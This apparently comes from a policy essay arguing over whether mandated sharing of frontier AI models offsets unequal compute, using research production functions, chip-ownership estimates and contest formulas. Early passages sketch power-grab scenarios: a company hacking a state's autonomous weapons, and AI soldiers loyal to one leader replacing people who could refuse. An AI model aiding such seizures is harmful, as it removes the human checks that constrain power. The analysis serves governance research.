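Agents also need data and access to other people's systems. A large firm can use its own data to improve its agents, attract more customers with them and so collect more data. The audit office may have the legal right to demand the company's internal records, a right that more chips wouldn't give a rival firm. On the open web, a large fleet of agents attracts attention. Pattison and colleagues describe how websites used to detect automated visitors partly because they sent requests faster than a person could. In 2000 an American court barred an auction-listing service from searching eBay with automated software, which had generated about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. Websites now block agents less reliably,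 because an agent can use a browser in which its user has already logged in, and developers keep finding ways around new defences. A rich company can also pay the platform for access.

Trust is harder to produce in bulk. A million messages from unknown senders may persuade fewer people than one from a family doctor. Money can buy some trust indirectly, such as by buying a respected newspaper or hiring a popular spokesman. But readers may leave the newspaper once they see what its new owner is using it for.

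A weapon design has no military effect until someone builds the weapon. The company could buy factories or hire manufacturers, but construction takes time and is hard to hide. Robots could eventually make construction cheaper. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once production grows, though it acknowledges that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks. It also describes how the company could instead hack into autonomous weapons that a state's army has already deployed, which would turn a lead in cyber work into military force without a production delay.

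Money buys legal authority less directly than it buys any other input to power. Six million copies of a model can't issue a warrant or command a regiment, because warrants and orders work only if other people accept them. In Forethought's example, a supreme court that claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive without any basis would be unlikely to get the army's support. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom can refuse. Forethought also mentions, without judging its plausibility, a scenario in which a company with a lasting monopoly legally acquires most of a country's resources and effectively becomes its government.

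A leader's power is limited when he needs people to cooperate. AI soldiers and officials loyal only to him would weaken this limit by replacing those people. To deploy them, he would need control of the army or the ministries as well as chips. Once he has that control, a rival with the same model and just as many chips may not be able to stop him.

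## The same model and unequal compute in AI research

AI research is the hardest case for a model-access mandate because its product is a better model. The company's copies can write any number of legal briefs without making the audit office's model worse, but a developer that has to share its current model can use it to help develop the next one, which nobody else has. Two parties that start with the same model can therefore be unequal within months.

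Suppose a public research institute replaces the audit office, which doesn't do AI research. The institute has a thousand chips, and the company assigns 300,000 of its million chips to research. Both receive the same model on the same day.

### A research production function

Chips supply AI research with two inputs. One is labor, meaning copies of a model that do the work of researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research proper. The other input is *experiment compute*, the computing power that goes into training and testing trial models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a formula. Leaving out a term that is the same for any two parties with the same algorithms, it is

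output = *F*<sup>*λ*</sup>, where *F* = (*g* × *E*<sup>*q*</sup> + (1 − *g*) × *L*<sup>*q*</sup>)<sup>1/*q*</sup> and *q* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *L* is the number of copies, *E* is experiment compute, *g* is the weight on experiments and *F* is total research effort. Doubling both *L* and *E* doubles *F*.

The exponent *λ* sets the penalty for working in parallel, which arises when copies duplicate or wait for one another's work. There is no penalty when *λ* is 1, and output grows with the square root of effort when *λ* is 0.5. If the company and the institute divide their chips the same way, the company has 300 times as much of each input, and at *λ* = 0.5 it produces about 17 times as much research. An improvement that takes the company 4.5 months would then take the institute six and a half years.

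The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how easily model copies and experiment compute can replace each other in research. At *σ* = 0, extra copies add nothing without extra experiment compute. When *σ* is below 1, the scarcer input caps research effort, no matter how plentiful the other is. When *σ* is 1 or above, there is no cap, because copies can make up for a shortage of experiment compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models.

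The table gives the company's research output as a multiple of the institute's, with *λ* = 0.5 and equal weight on the two inputs.

| What the company has 300 times as much of | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 1 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | 1 | 4.2 | 12 |
| Copies and experiment compute | 17 | 17 | 17 |

If experiments are the bottleneck, millions of AI researchers may speed up progress very little. But that doesn't help the institute catch up or make unequal compute matter less, because the company also has 300 times as much compute for experiments.

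A bottleneck can even make the institute's position worse. Suppose an informative experiment takes 10,000 chips for a week (an invented figure) and both sides give half their chips to experiments. The company finishes 15 experiments a week, while the institute finishes one every 20 weeks. The ratio is still 300 to 1, but the institute has to wait nearly five months to learn whether its first idea worked before it can use the result to choose a second.

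A chip that is running copies of the model can't run experiments at the same time. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, argues that AI labs are short of computing power for experiments, not researchers. On this view, a lab should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people. That follows only if the lab already has more good ideas than it can test. Dean forecasts that the leading company of 2027 will use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If the company in the example used one chip for copies for every five for experiments, its 300,000 chips would run about a million copies instead of 6 million.

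Inference Magazine also quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team, who guessed that the Gemini program might go five times faster with ten times the compute. That implies an exponent of 0.7, so 300 times the compute would give 54 times the output. But this figure extrapolates far beyond the tenfold increase in what was only a casual guess.

### Estimates of substitution and of the parallel penalty

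Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs used more of it per employee. The size of that shift indicates how readily they replaced one with the other. Using raw compute as the measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* at 2.58, which means compute and researchers are good substitutes.

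But as frontier models grow, experiments may have to grow with them to be informative. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each lab could afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than pay, and the estimate of *σ* is about zero, which means copies can't replace experiments at all. The same data therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether experiments have to be near the size of a frontier model.

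The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define research compute differently, but the estimate puts the ratio of research to training compute at nine to one, very far from the assumed one to three. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

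Informed people also disagree about what faster labor would achieve by itself. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed. The observed gain was four times, so doubling would take a speed-up of about 40 times. The post's own guess is that 5 times would be enough, and it interprets a model by the AI Futures Project as implying about 8. If progress follows a power of labor, 300 times the labor would speed up progress by 3, 12 and 7 times respectively under these three estimates. The estimates are for researchers who work faster, and additional copies at the same speed would probably help less.

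Estimates of *λ* are no firmer. Whitfill and Wu assume that it is at most 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average estimates from three fields of AI research and get 1.40, which means that extra researchers bring more than proportional gains. With that value, the company would produce nearly 3,000 times as much research as the institute. Chan and colleagues warn that such formulas may fail for extremely large amounts of labor. They add that the estimates measure labor by counting the people listed on published papers, which can miss contributors in neighboring fields. A *λ* of 0.5 is only an illustration, but the evidence is not good enough to replace it with a measured value.

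### What developers report about their own research

Nearly all the evidence on how much AI research is already done by AI systems comes from the companies that sell them. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's September 2026 statement that the share of its research and development led by Claude rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Claude leads work when it completes it with only high-level human supervision.

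The work that AI doesn't do limits how much it can speed up a project. If 26% of a project took no time at all and the rest had to happen in sequence as before, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. At Anthropic, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the ones that only people can do hold back the others.

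On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning still made up a minimal part of the agents' output.

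OpenAI also disclosed that its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day on agents at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. To match the median, an institute with 100 researchers would pay about $15 million a year, assuming 250 working days. Matching the 90th percentile would cost $175 million. Even with equal access to the model and equal prices, the institute's researchers could have far less AI help than OpenAI's.

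OpenAI describes compute as a limit on research that may matter more as other limits ease. In August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Because an owner can easily move chips between models, a rule about one model may change which research the owner does more than how much.

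### Whether a lead feeds on itself

Better models could help the company make even better ones. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop leads to *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labor and computing power stay fixed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

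Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and gave engineers no clear gain in productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure may be further below the threshold, though they expect it to rise. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests the figure may have risen a good deal since early 2026, but it did not publish the share itself. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration very loose and wrote that they could not rule out an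 extended and rapid acceleration.

Seventeen times the research output is enough for the company to pull ahead of the institute, even without self-sustaining acceleration. In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), higher research productivity speeds up progress but doesn't determine whether gains compound from one generation to the next. That depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one and how quickly further progress gets harder. If extra chips act like higher productivity, they give the company a lead whether or not gains compound, and the lead grows if they do.

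A shortage of experiment compute could also stop the loop. Whitfill and Wu show that if *σ* is below 1, AI labor alone produces explosive progress only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, a condition they consider fairly implausible. Agents may also soon run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up a small training program that people had already highly optimized, and that the models made only small contributions. If the company's agents get stuck like this, the institute's agents can find the same easy improvements later, and the gap may close.

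### Leaks and imitation

A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's failures. The training program in METR's test comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a project in which contributors had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated from interviews and an AI model's ratings that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that didn't work. At that rate, the whole speed-up would take around 5,600 hours, while copying the finished program takes almost none. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, but even if it is several times too high, copying takes far less work than discovery. This helps explain why followers can stay close. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

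An idea that leaks may still help the institute less than it helps the company. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains to developers with a lot of training compute and relatively small gains to those with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms for the first stage of training make developers 2.5 times as efficient each year at the frontier but only 1.5 times at small scale. At those rates, the company would become nearly 16 times as efficient over three years and the institute 3.4 times, even if the institute learned every idea on the same day as the company.

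Ideas may also leak less as AI systems take over the research. Employees who change jobs take what they know with them, but fewer employees will know how a model was developed if other models did most of the research. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside the company seeing it.

### Sharing each new model at once

A mandate could also cover future models. If the company had to share every new model on the day it began using it, its lead in research would no longer give it a better model than the institute's, though it would still run 300 times as many copies. The longer the company could use a new model internally before sharing it, the weaker the mandate would be.

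Outsiders can seldom measure that delay. The programmer Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $150 to about $600 after late July. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI released in early September as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it about six weeks before the first customers did.

How much six weeks matters depends on the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that software improvements alone currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. In their scenario of full automation, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as today. The table applies this scenario to a company that shares each model after a fixed delay. It shows the company's efficiency divided by that of the newest model it has shared.

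| Delay before sharing | At today's pace | After 17 months of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One week | 1.04 | 1.4 |
| Six weeks | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Three months | 1.6 | 14 |

A three-month delay is a modest handicap today but would be a severe one in the scenario. If the gains reduced the compute needed to run a model instead of the compute needed to train it, they would act like extra chips and raise the company's advantage from 300-fold to 4,200-fold.

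The scenario leaves out bottlenecks in compute and data, and it assumes that the returns to research effort stay as high as they have been. Chan and colleagues use a measure of these returns, *r*, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the fields the plausible range extends below 1. If *r* is below 1, progress would slow down, and a three-month delay would matter less each year.

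Developers have good reasons to test a model before they release it, so a rule against any delay could lead to the release of dangerous models. But a government could also shorten the gap between internal use and release by making the company wait to use the model itself. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators might have to test a model before the developer uses it internally, in which case testing would no longer give the developer a head start. The auditors and AI safety institutes in Forethought's proposal could also get access to a new model on its first day without a general release.

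The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. A developer can use unfinished versions while training continues, and it could improve a model a little every day without announcing a successor. A shared model also doesn't come with the training methods and experimental results behind it. The institute would have the company's latest model but wouldn't know how to make a better one, and with a thousand chips it would struggle to find out. If the company stopped sharing, the institute would have only the last model it received, and at today's pace the company would be twice as efficient within 4.5 months.

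## Who controls inference compute and whether the gap lasts

Premise 4 of the objection is that control of inference compute is unequal and will stay so. This is a claim about real chips, although the figures of a million chips for the company and a thousand for the audit office are invented. How unequal it is depends on what counts as control.

### Four kinds of control

An actor can own chips, lease them, decide what runs on them, or have the power to cut off whoever is using them. A company that runs its own models in its own data centers has all four kinds of control, but often different companies hold them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

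AI developers also rent compute from competitors. xAI, a developer that is now part of SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI, owns Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In 2026 it agreed to lease all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). From early 2027, either company can end the lease on 90 days' notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

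| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who decides what they run | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind uses Google's chips | Google | Google | Google |
| Anthropic leases Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | SpaceXAI, with notice |
| The audit office rents a thousand chips | A cloud company | The audit office | The cloud company |
| The audit office buys tokens | The provider or its landlord | The provider | The provider |

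In a contest that lasts a week, whoever decides what the chips run has the advantage, because a chip owner that must give 90 days' notice can't lawfully intervene in time. Over several years, leases end and ownership matters more. An audit office is in the weakest position if it buys inference from the company it is auditing. It could instead run published weights on rented chips, but it would then depend on the cloud company.

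Cloud companies also sell access to Claude and OpenAI's models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developers may be unable to move this compute to research. This compute made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. The chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI includes the cloud companies' chips in its total for Anthropic, which pays for them, but not in its total for OpenAI, which didn't pay for Microsoft's.

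### Estimates of who uses the chips

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference combined at the end of December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
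| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The company in the example, with its million chips, is about the size of Meta's laboratory at that time. OpenAI had roughly 1,700 times as much compute as a thousand-chip audit office but less than three times as much as SpaceXAI. The large gap was between these five and almost everyone else, and it isn't certain which of the five had the most.

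The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this to a number of chips using Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million chips. The main source for Anthropic is a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. It put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch AI had to guess how their parent companies divide their chips among frontier AI, advertising and other uses.

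In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20% to 30% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. The September medians for the three developers add up to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which is 22% of the larger number and 30% of the smaller.

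Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but their AI laboratories may have used only half of that. The five developers together therefore probably used less than half of the world total. Much of the rest probably went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, and models for images, video and biology. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work.

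Developers rank differently depending on whether we count the compute they own or the compute they use. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents, more than three times what DeepMind used, while OpenAI owned very few. If Google took chips back from its cloud customers and advertising systems, it could have far more compute for a project of its own than any other developer. OpenAI would have almost none if all the companies it rents from ended their leases.

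By these estimates, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, so everyone else together had six to nine times as much. No developer is close to a monopoly on chips. But the chips that run an advertising company's recommendation system don't add to an audit office's inference compute unless the company agrees to lend them.

Compute is more concentrated by country. Gomes cites a 2025 analysis by Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI in which the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, leaving about a tenth for all other countries. He also cites a 2024 count in which the two countries hosted 49 cloud regions with GPUs and the rest of the world 52. The second count makes compute look more evenly spread, but it counts small and huge sites equally. A cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it. An audit office in Europe can rent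 American chips, but then the American government, as well as the cloud company, may be able to cut off its access.

### Taking compute back from customers

A developer that uses a million chips would have to stop other work to give all of them to a private project. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and gave research a larger share in 2024.

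When Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, it disclosed spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27% went to serving paying customers and about 7% to free access. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. These are shares of spending, so the shares of chips may differ somewhat.

At these shares, Anthropic would have only about 1.5 times as much compute for its own purposes if it cut off every customer and free user. With an even split, OpenAI would have twice as much. A factor of two hardly matters to an audit office that already has hundreds of times less compute than the developer. A developer already uses for itself most of the compute it could turn to a political purpose, and diverting that compute would slow its research rather than reduce its sales.

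A developer can switch part of its chip fleet to other tasks quickly. DeepSeek moved servers from serving users to research and training every night when demand fell, and OpenAI reassigned most of the chips it freed in August 2026 within a week. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". If the developer's project uses the same model as its customers, the chips already hold the right weights, and the developer only has to send them different requests. Moving from inference to a large training run would be harder, because the chips need fast connections to one another and some may be in different data centers. The DeepSeek and OpenAI shifts were partial, so they don't establish how quickly a developer could redirect its entire fleet.

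The cost of turning away customers is easier to estimate. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or $6.84 in revenue for each dollar spent serving them. If revenue fell in proportion to compute, diverting half of the compute that serves customers for a month would cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion in sales. The loss might be smaller at first, because subscribers have already paid for the month, and larger later if customers moved to a competitor.

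Customers would notice if their service stopped, but they might not recognise a smaller diversion of compute. Anthropic stated in its filing that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. Its customers are used to limits, and a slightly lower one would look like part of the shortage. A regulator could detect the change only if it had figures on what the chips were running.

### The argument that large budgets lose their advantage

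*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by three researchers at MIT, presents the most developed argument against the forecast in premise 4. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows every year, with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from progress that neither has to pay for. Each year, hardware performs 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective.

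The researchers measure performance by *loss*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. With effective training compute *C*, the loss is

*L* = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

No amount of compute can lower the 1.7 floor. The leading developer also starts with $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Putting these assumptions into the formula gives the following figures.

| Years since the start | Leading developer's budget | Its loss above the floor | Meek developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
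|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the ratio of the budgets keeps growing, because both developers are approaching the same minimum loss and the leader gets near it first. The peak comes after about ten years with an older estimate of how loss falls with compute.

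For a user who runs a model instead of training one, the researchers assume a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens. They also assume that inference prices fall ninefold a year, the slowest of several estimates, so the user can afford a model nine times as large each year. In their analysis, efficient training requires compute proportional to the square of model size. The effective training compute behind the user's model therefore grows 81-fold a year from size alone, and about 227-fold with better algorithms. The best model's training compute grows only 14-fold a year, so the user soon catches up and can then run the best model.

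If this is right, people on small budgets will get good models without a model-access mandate. But the fixed budget is a price per token, so the argument concerns the quality of each copy, which a mandate already equalizes. Even if the best model costs a cent per million tokens, users get only as many tokens as they can pay for. The audit office could have the company's model on the first day, and the company could still run 300 times as many copies.

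The researchers also think extra inference compute brings diminishing returns. They rely on an earlier model in which a developer can double training compute, halve inference compute and get the same performance. They are less sure that returns diminish for systems that learn from data they generate themselves, and they say the gap between opponents in competitive games might keep widening as one side's compute grows.

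Their evidence from actual models is mixed. They compared the best score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with the best score among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap was largest in 2023 and 2024 and then narrowed quickly. When they compared models by size instead of price, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, but they had data only for open models and considered the result inconclusive.

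### Scores with and without a ceiling

A year later, three of the same researchers and two co-authors show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the conclusion depends on how one measures performance. They call a measure *meek* if the gap between two developers eventually disappears even though one developer's compute grows exponentially faster, and *mighty* otherwise.

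Any measure with an upper limit is meek, since both sides end up close to the limit. Given some conditions on the shape of the curve, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That condition is very demanding, because the double logarithm rises only from 3.8 to 4.5 when compute rises from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> operations.

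The same improvement in a model can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose one model gets 99% of its decisions right and another 99.99%. Their accuracy differs by less than one percentage point, but over a million decisions the first makes 10,000 mistakes and the second 100. A student who needs help with homework would hardly notice the difference, but a bank that lets the model approve payments would. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute under a common scaling law. A developer with a large budget can therefore keep reducing errors long after accuracy has nearly stopped rising.

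Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a bigger computer is no more useful for beating people, though it may still help against another chess program. In several board games, researchers found that a program's strength grew as a power of its training compute, and that its chance of winning followed the contest formula, with compute as the effort.

Fogelson and colleagues extend their analysis to two actors that have equally good models but unequal inference budgets. The gap closes on benchmarks because nobody can score more than 100%. They also cite an experiment in which game-playing programs stopped gaining strength from extra inference, so some contests may also become equal.

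But this result applies to using more inference on a single task. An actor can instead keep the inference per task fixed and do more tasks, as the company does when it searches 300 times as many programs for flaws. Fogelson and colleagues leave to future work how this affects economic returns, and they expect the answer to vary by field. Their result is also about the long run. On a meek measure the gap usually widens before it closes, and a company could use its lead in the meantime to gain a position that doesn't depend on chips. In a competition where the best entry takes the whole prize, the actor with more compute could keep winning even when its lead is tiny.

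### Prices, open models and the shortage of 2026

Inference has become much cheaper for a given level of performance. Gomes cites a Stanford report that the price of performance comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. He also cites Epoch AI's finding that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and performance level. The best models haven't become cheap in the same way. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 per million output tokens in autumn 2026.

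The price of a task can fall faster or more slowly than the price of a token, because models differ in how many tokens they need. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 did, so a customer can run about 1.67 times as many tasks for the same money. Anthropic also says that it preserved its margins, according to Tom's Hardware. If that means the same percentage margin, its own cost per task also fell by about 40%, and it too can run about 1.67 times as many tasks for the same money. In that case, customers can run more tasks than before but haven't caught up with Anthropic.

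Meanwhile, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. The same work can still get cheaper while chip time gets more expensive. If a better model does the work in a tenth of the chip time and the price of chip time rises by 30%, the work costs 13% as much as before.

Anyone with enough chips can run a good open-weight model. Fogelson and colleagues write that these models often match expensive proprietary ones within a year, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of about four months. After that delay, a developer can no longer cut off the audit office just by refusing to serve it, because the office can run an open model elsewhere. But the company can download the open model too, and it has more chips to run it on.

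Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. As an illustration, it supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and that their compute keeps growing a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

Epoch AI warns that there isn't enough evidence for stable trend lines. Two developers also can't increase their compute faster than the world does forever, because they would eventually be using all of it. Spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leading developers used most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling theirs only if that spending more than doubled every year. Their growth may therefore slow within a few years, which would stop the gap from widening but wouldn't close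 it.

Demand for inference compute may be growing faster than supply. In a study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows 3.4-fold a year at a fixed model size. Two rough proxies for demand, the tokens Google processes and an estimate for all providers, had each grown about tenfold in a year. These totals don't separate small models from large ones, so the comparison is uncertain. If the trends continue, Epoch AI expects people who can pay to bid up the price of the best models while everyday users move to smaller ones. It also expects those smaller models to match today's best models quickly.

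A shortage hurts small buyers more than developers with long contracts. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it warns in its filing that computing bought at short notice usually costs more per unit. An audit office that suddenly needs a thousand chips for an investigation has to buy at short notice. Even if it can afford them, the cloud companies may have already promised their chips to someone else.

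Long contracts could also lead to a surplus of computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to roughly $518 billion of computing over ten years and owes about 80% of it whether or not customers use the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Tom's Hardware adds up the named deals to get about $800 billion, but that total includes estimates and maximum amounts. If demand fell short, chip rental prices would probably drop, and the audit office could afford more chips. But Anthropic would also have idle chips, which it could use for its own purposes at little extra cost.

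### More copies for everyone

Suppose models need only a tenth of the chip time, and the price of inference falls tenfold as a result. The company's 300,000 chips can run 60 million copies instead of 6 million, and the office's 1,000 chips can run 200,000 instead of 20,000. Both can do ten times as much work, but the ratio is still 300 to 1. The table compares this with other changes, using the same illustrative rate of 20 copies per chip.

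| Change | Company's copies | Office's copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 million | 20,000 | 300 |
| Every copy needs a tenth of the chip time | 60 million | 200,000 | 300 |
| Both sides triple their chips | 18 million | 60,000 | 300 |
| The company quadruples its chips and the office keeps its budget | 24 million | 26,000 | 923 |
| Only the office gets ten times as many chips | 6 million | 200,000 | 30 |

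In the fourth row, the office gets 30% more computing each year for the same money, which is about how fast AI chips have improved per dollar. This row is most like the recent past if the company grows like OpenAI and the office has a flat budget, as many public bodies do. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality*, a position paper about access to compute for research, also argues that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits will not resolve the inequality by themselves.

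Whether the unchanged ratio matters depends on the task. Suppose each attempt at a task has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and the office can afford 100 attempts while the company can afford 30,000. The next table shows what happens as inference gets cheaper for both. The last column gives the company's chance of beating the office in a contest with a decisiveness of *r* = 0.5.

| Fall in the price of inference | Office solves the task | Company solves the task | Company wins the contest |
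|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 94.5% |
| Tenfold | 63% | over 99.9% | 94.5% |
| Hundredfold | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 94.5% |

On the task, the company's advantage disappears because success can't go above 100% and the office eventually reaches that limit too. The absolute amount of compute matters here, as it does for someone who needs help with a benefits claim or a court that has to read a fixed set of documents. In the contest, both sides' efforts grow tenfold, so the factor of ten cancels out of the formula and the office is no better off.

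The office could even be worse off. In Hirshleifer's alternative model, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts, so multiplying both efforts by ten also multiplies the difference by ten. A company that wins 60% of its contests with the office at today's prices would then win 98% of them.

A task can also turn into a contest, as it might for the regulator that needed $75,000 to read a company's AI records. If the price fell tenfold, the company might respond by running ten times as many copies of its AI, which would produce ten times as many records. Reading them all would then still cost $75,000.

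## What sharing a model achieves while compute stays unequal

Premise 5 of the objection is that the remaining inequality in compute is large enough to defeat the purpose of a model-access mandate. If that inequality lasts, the mandate's value depends on what it achieves while the company has 300 times as many chips as the audit office.

### Sharing the model or spreading the chips

Suppose each copy of the company's new model does the work of ten copies of the older model everyone else has. If the company keeps the new model to itself, its lead in AI work is 3,000 to 1. Sharing the model cuts the lead to 300 to 1. If the company instead keeps the model exclusive but both sides have the same number of chips, the lead is 10 to 1. The table shows the results of applying the contest formula to each lead, where a higher *r* makes a lead more decisive.

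| Model | Compute | Company's lead | Company wins, *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Concentrated | 3,000 to 1 | 69.0% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |
| Shared | Concentrated | 300 to 1 | 63.9% | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| Exclusive | Spread | 10 to 1 | 55.7% | 76.0% | 90.9% |
| Shared | Spread | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

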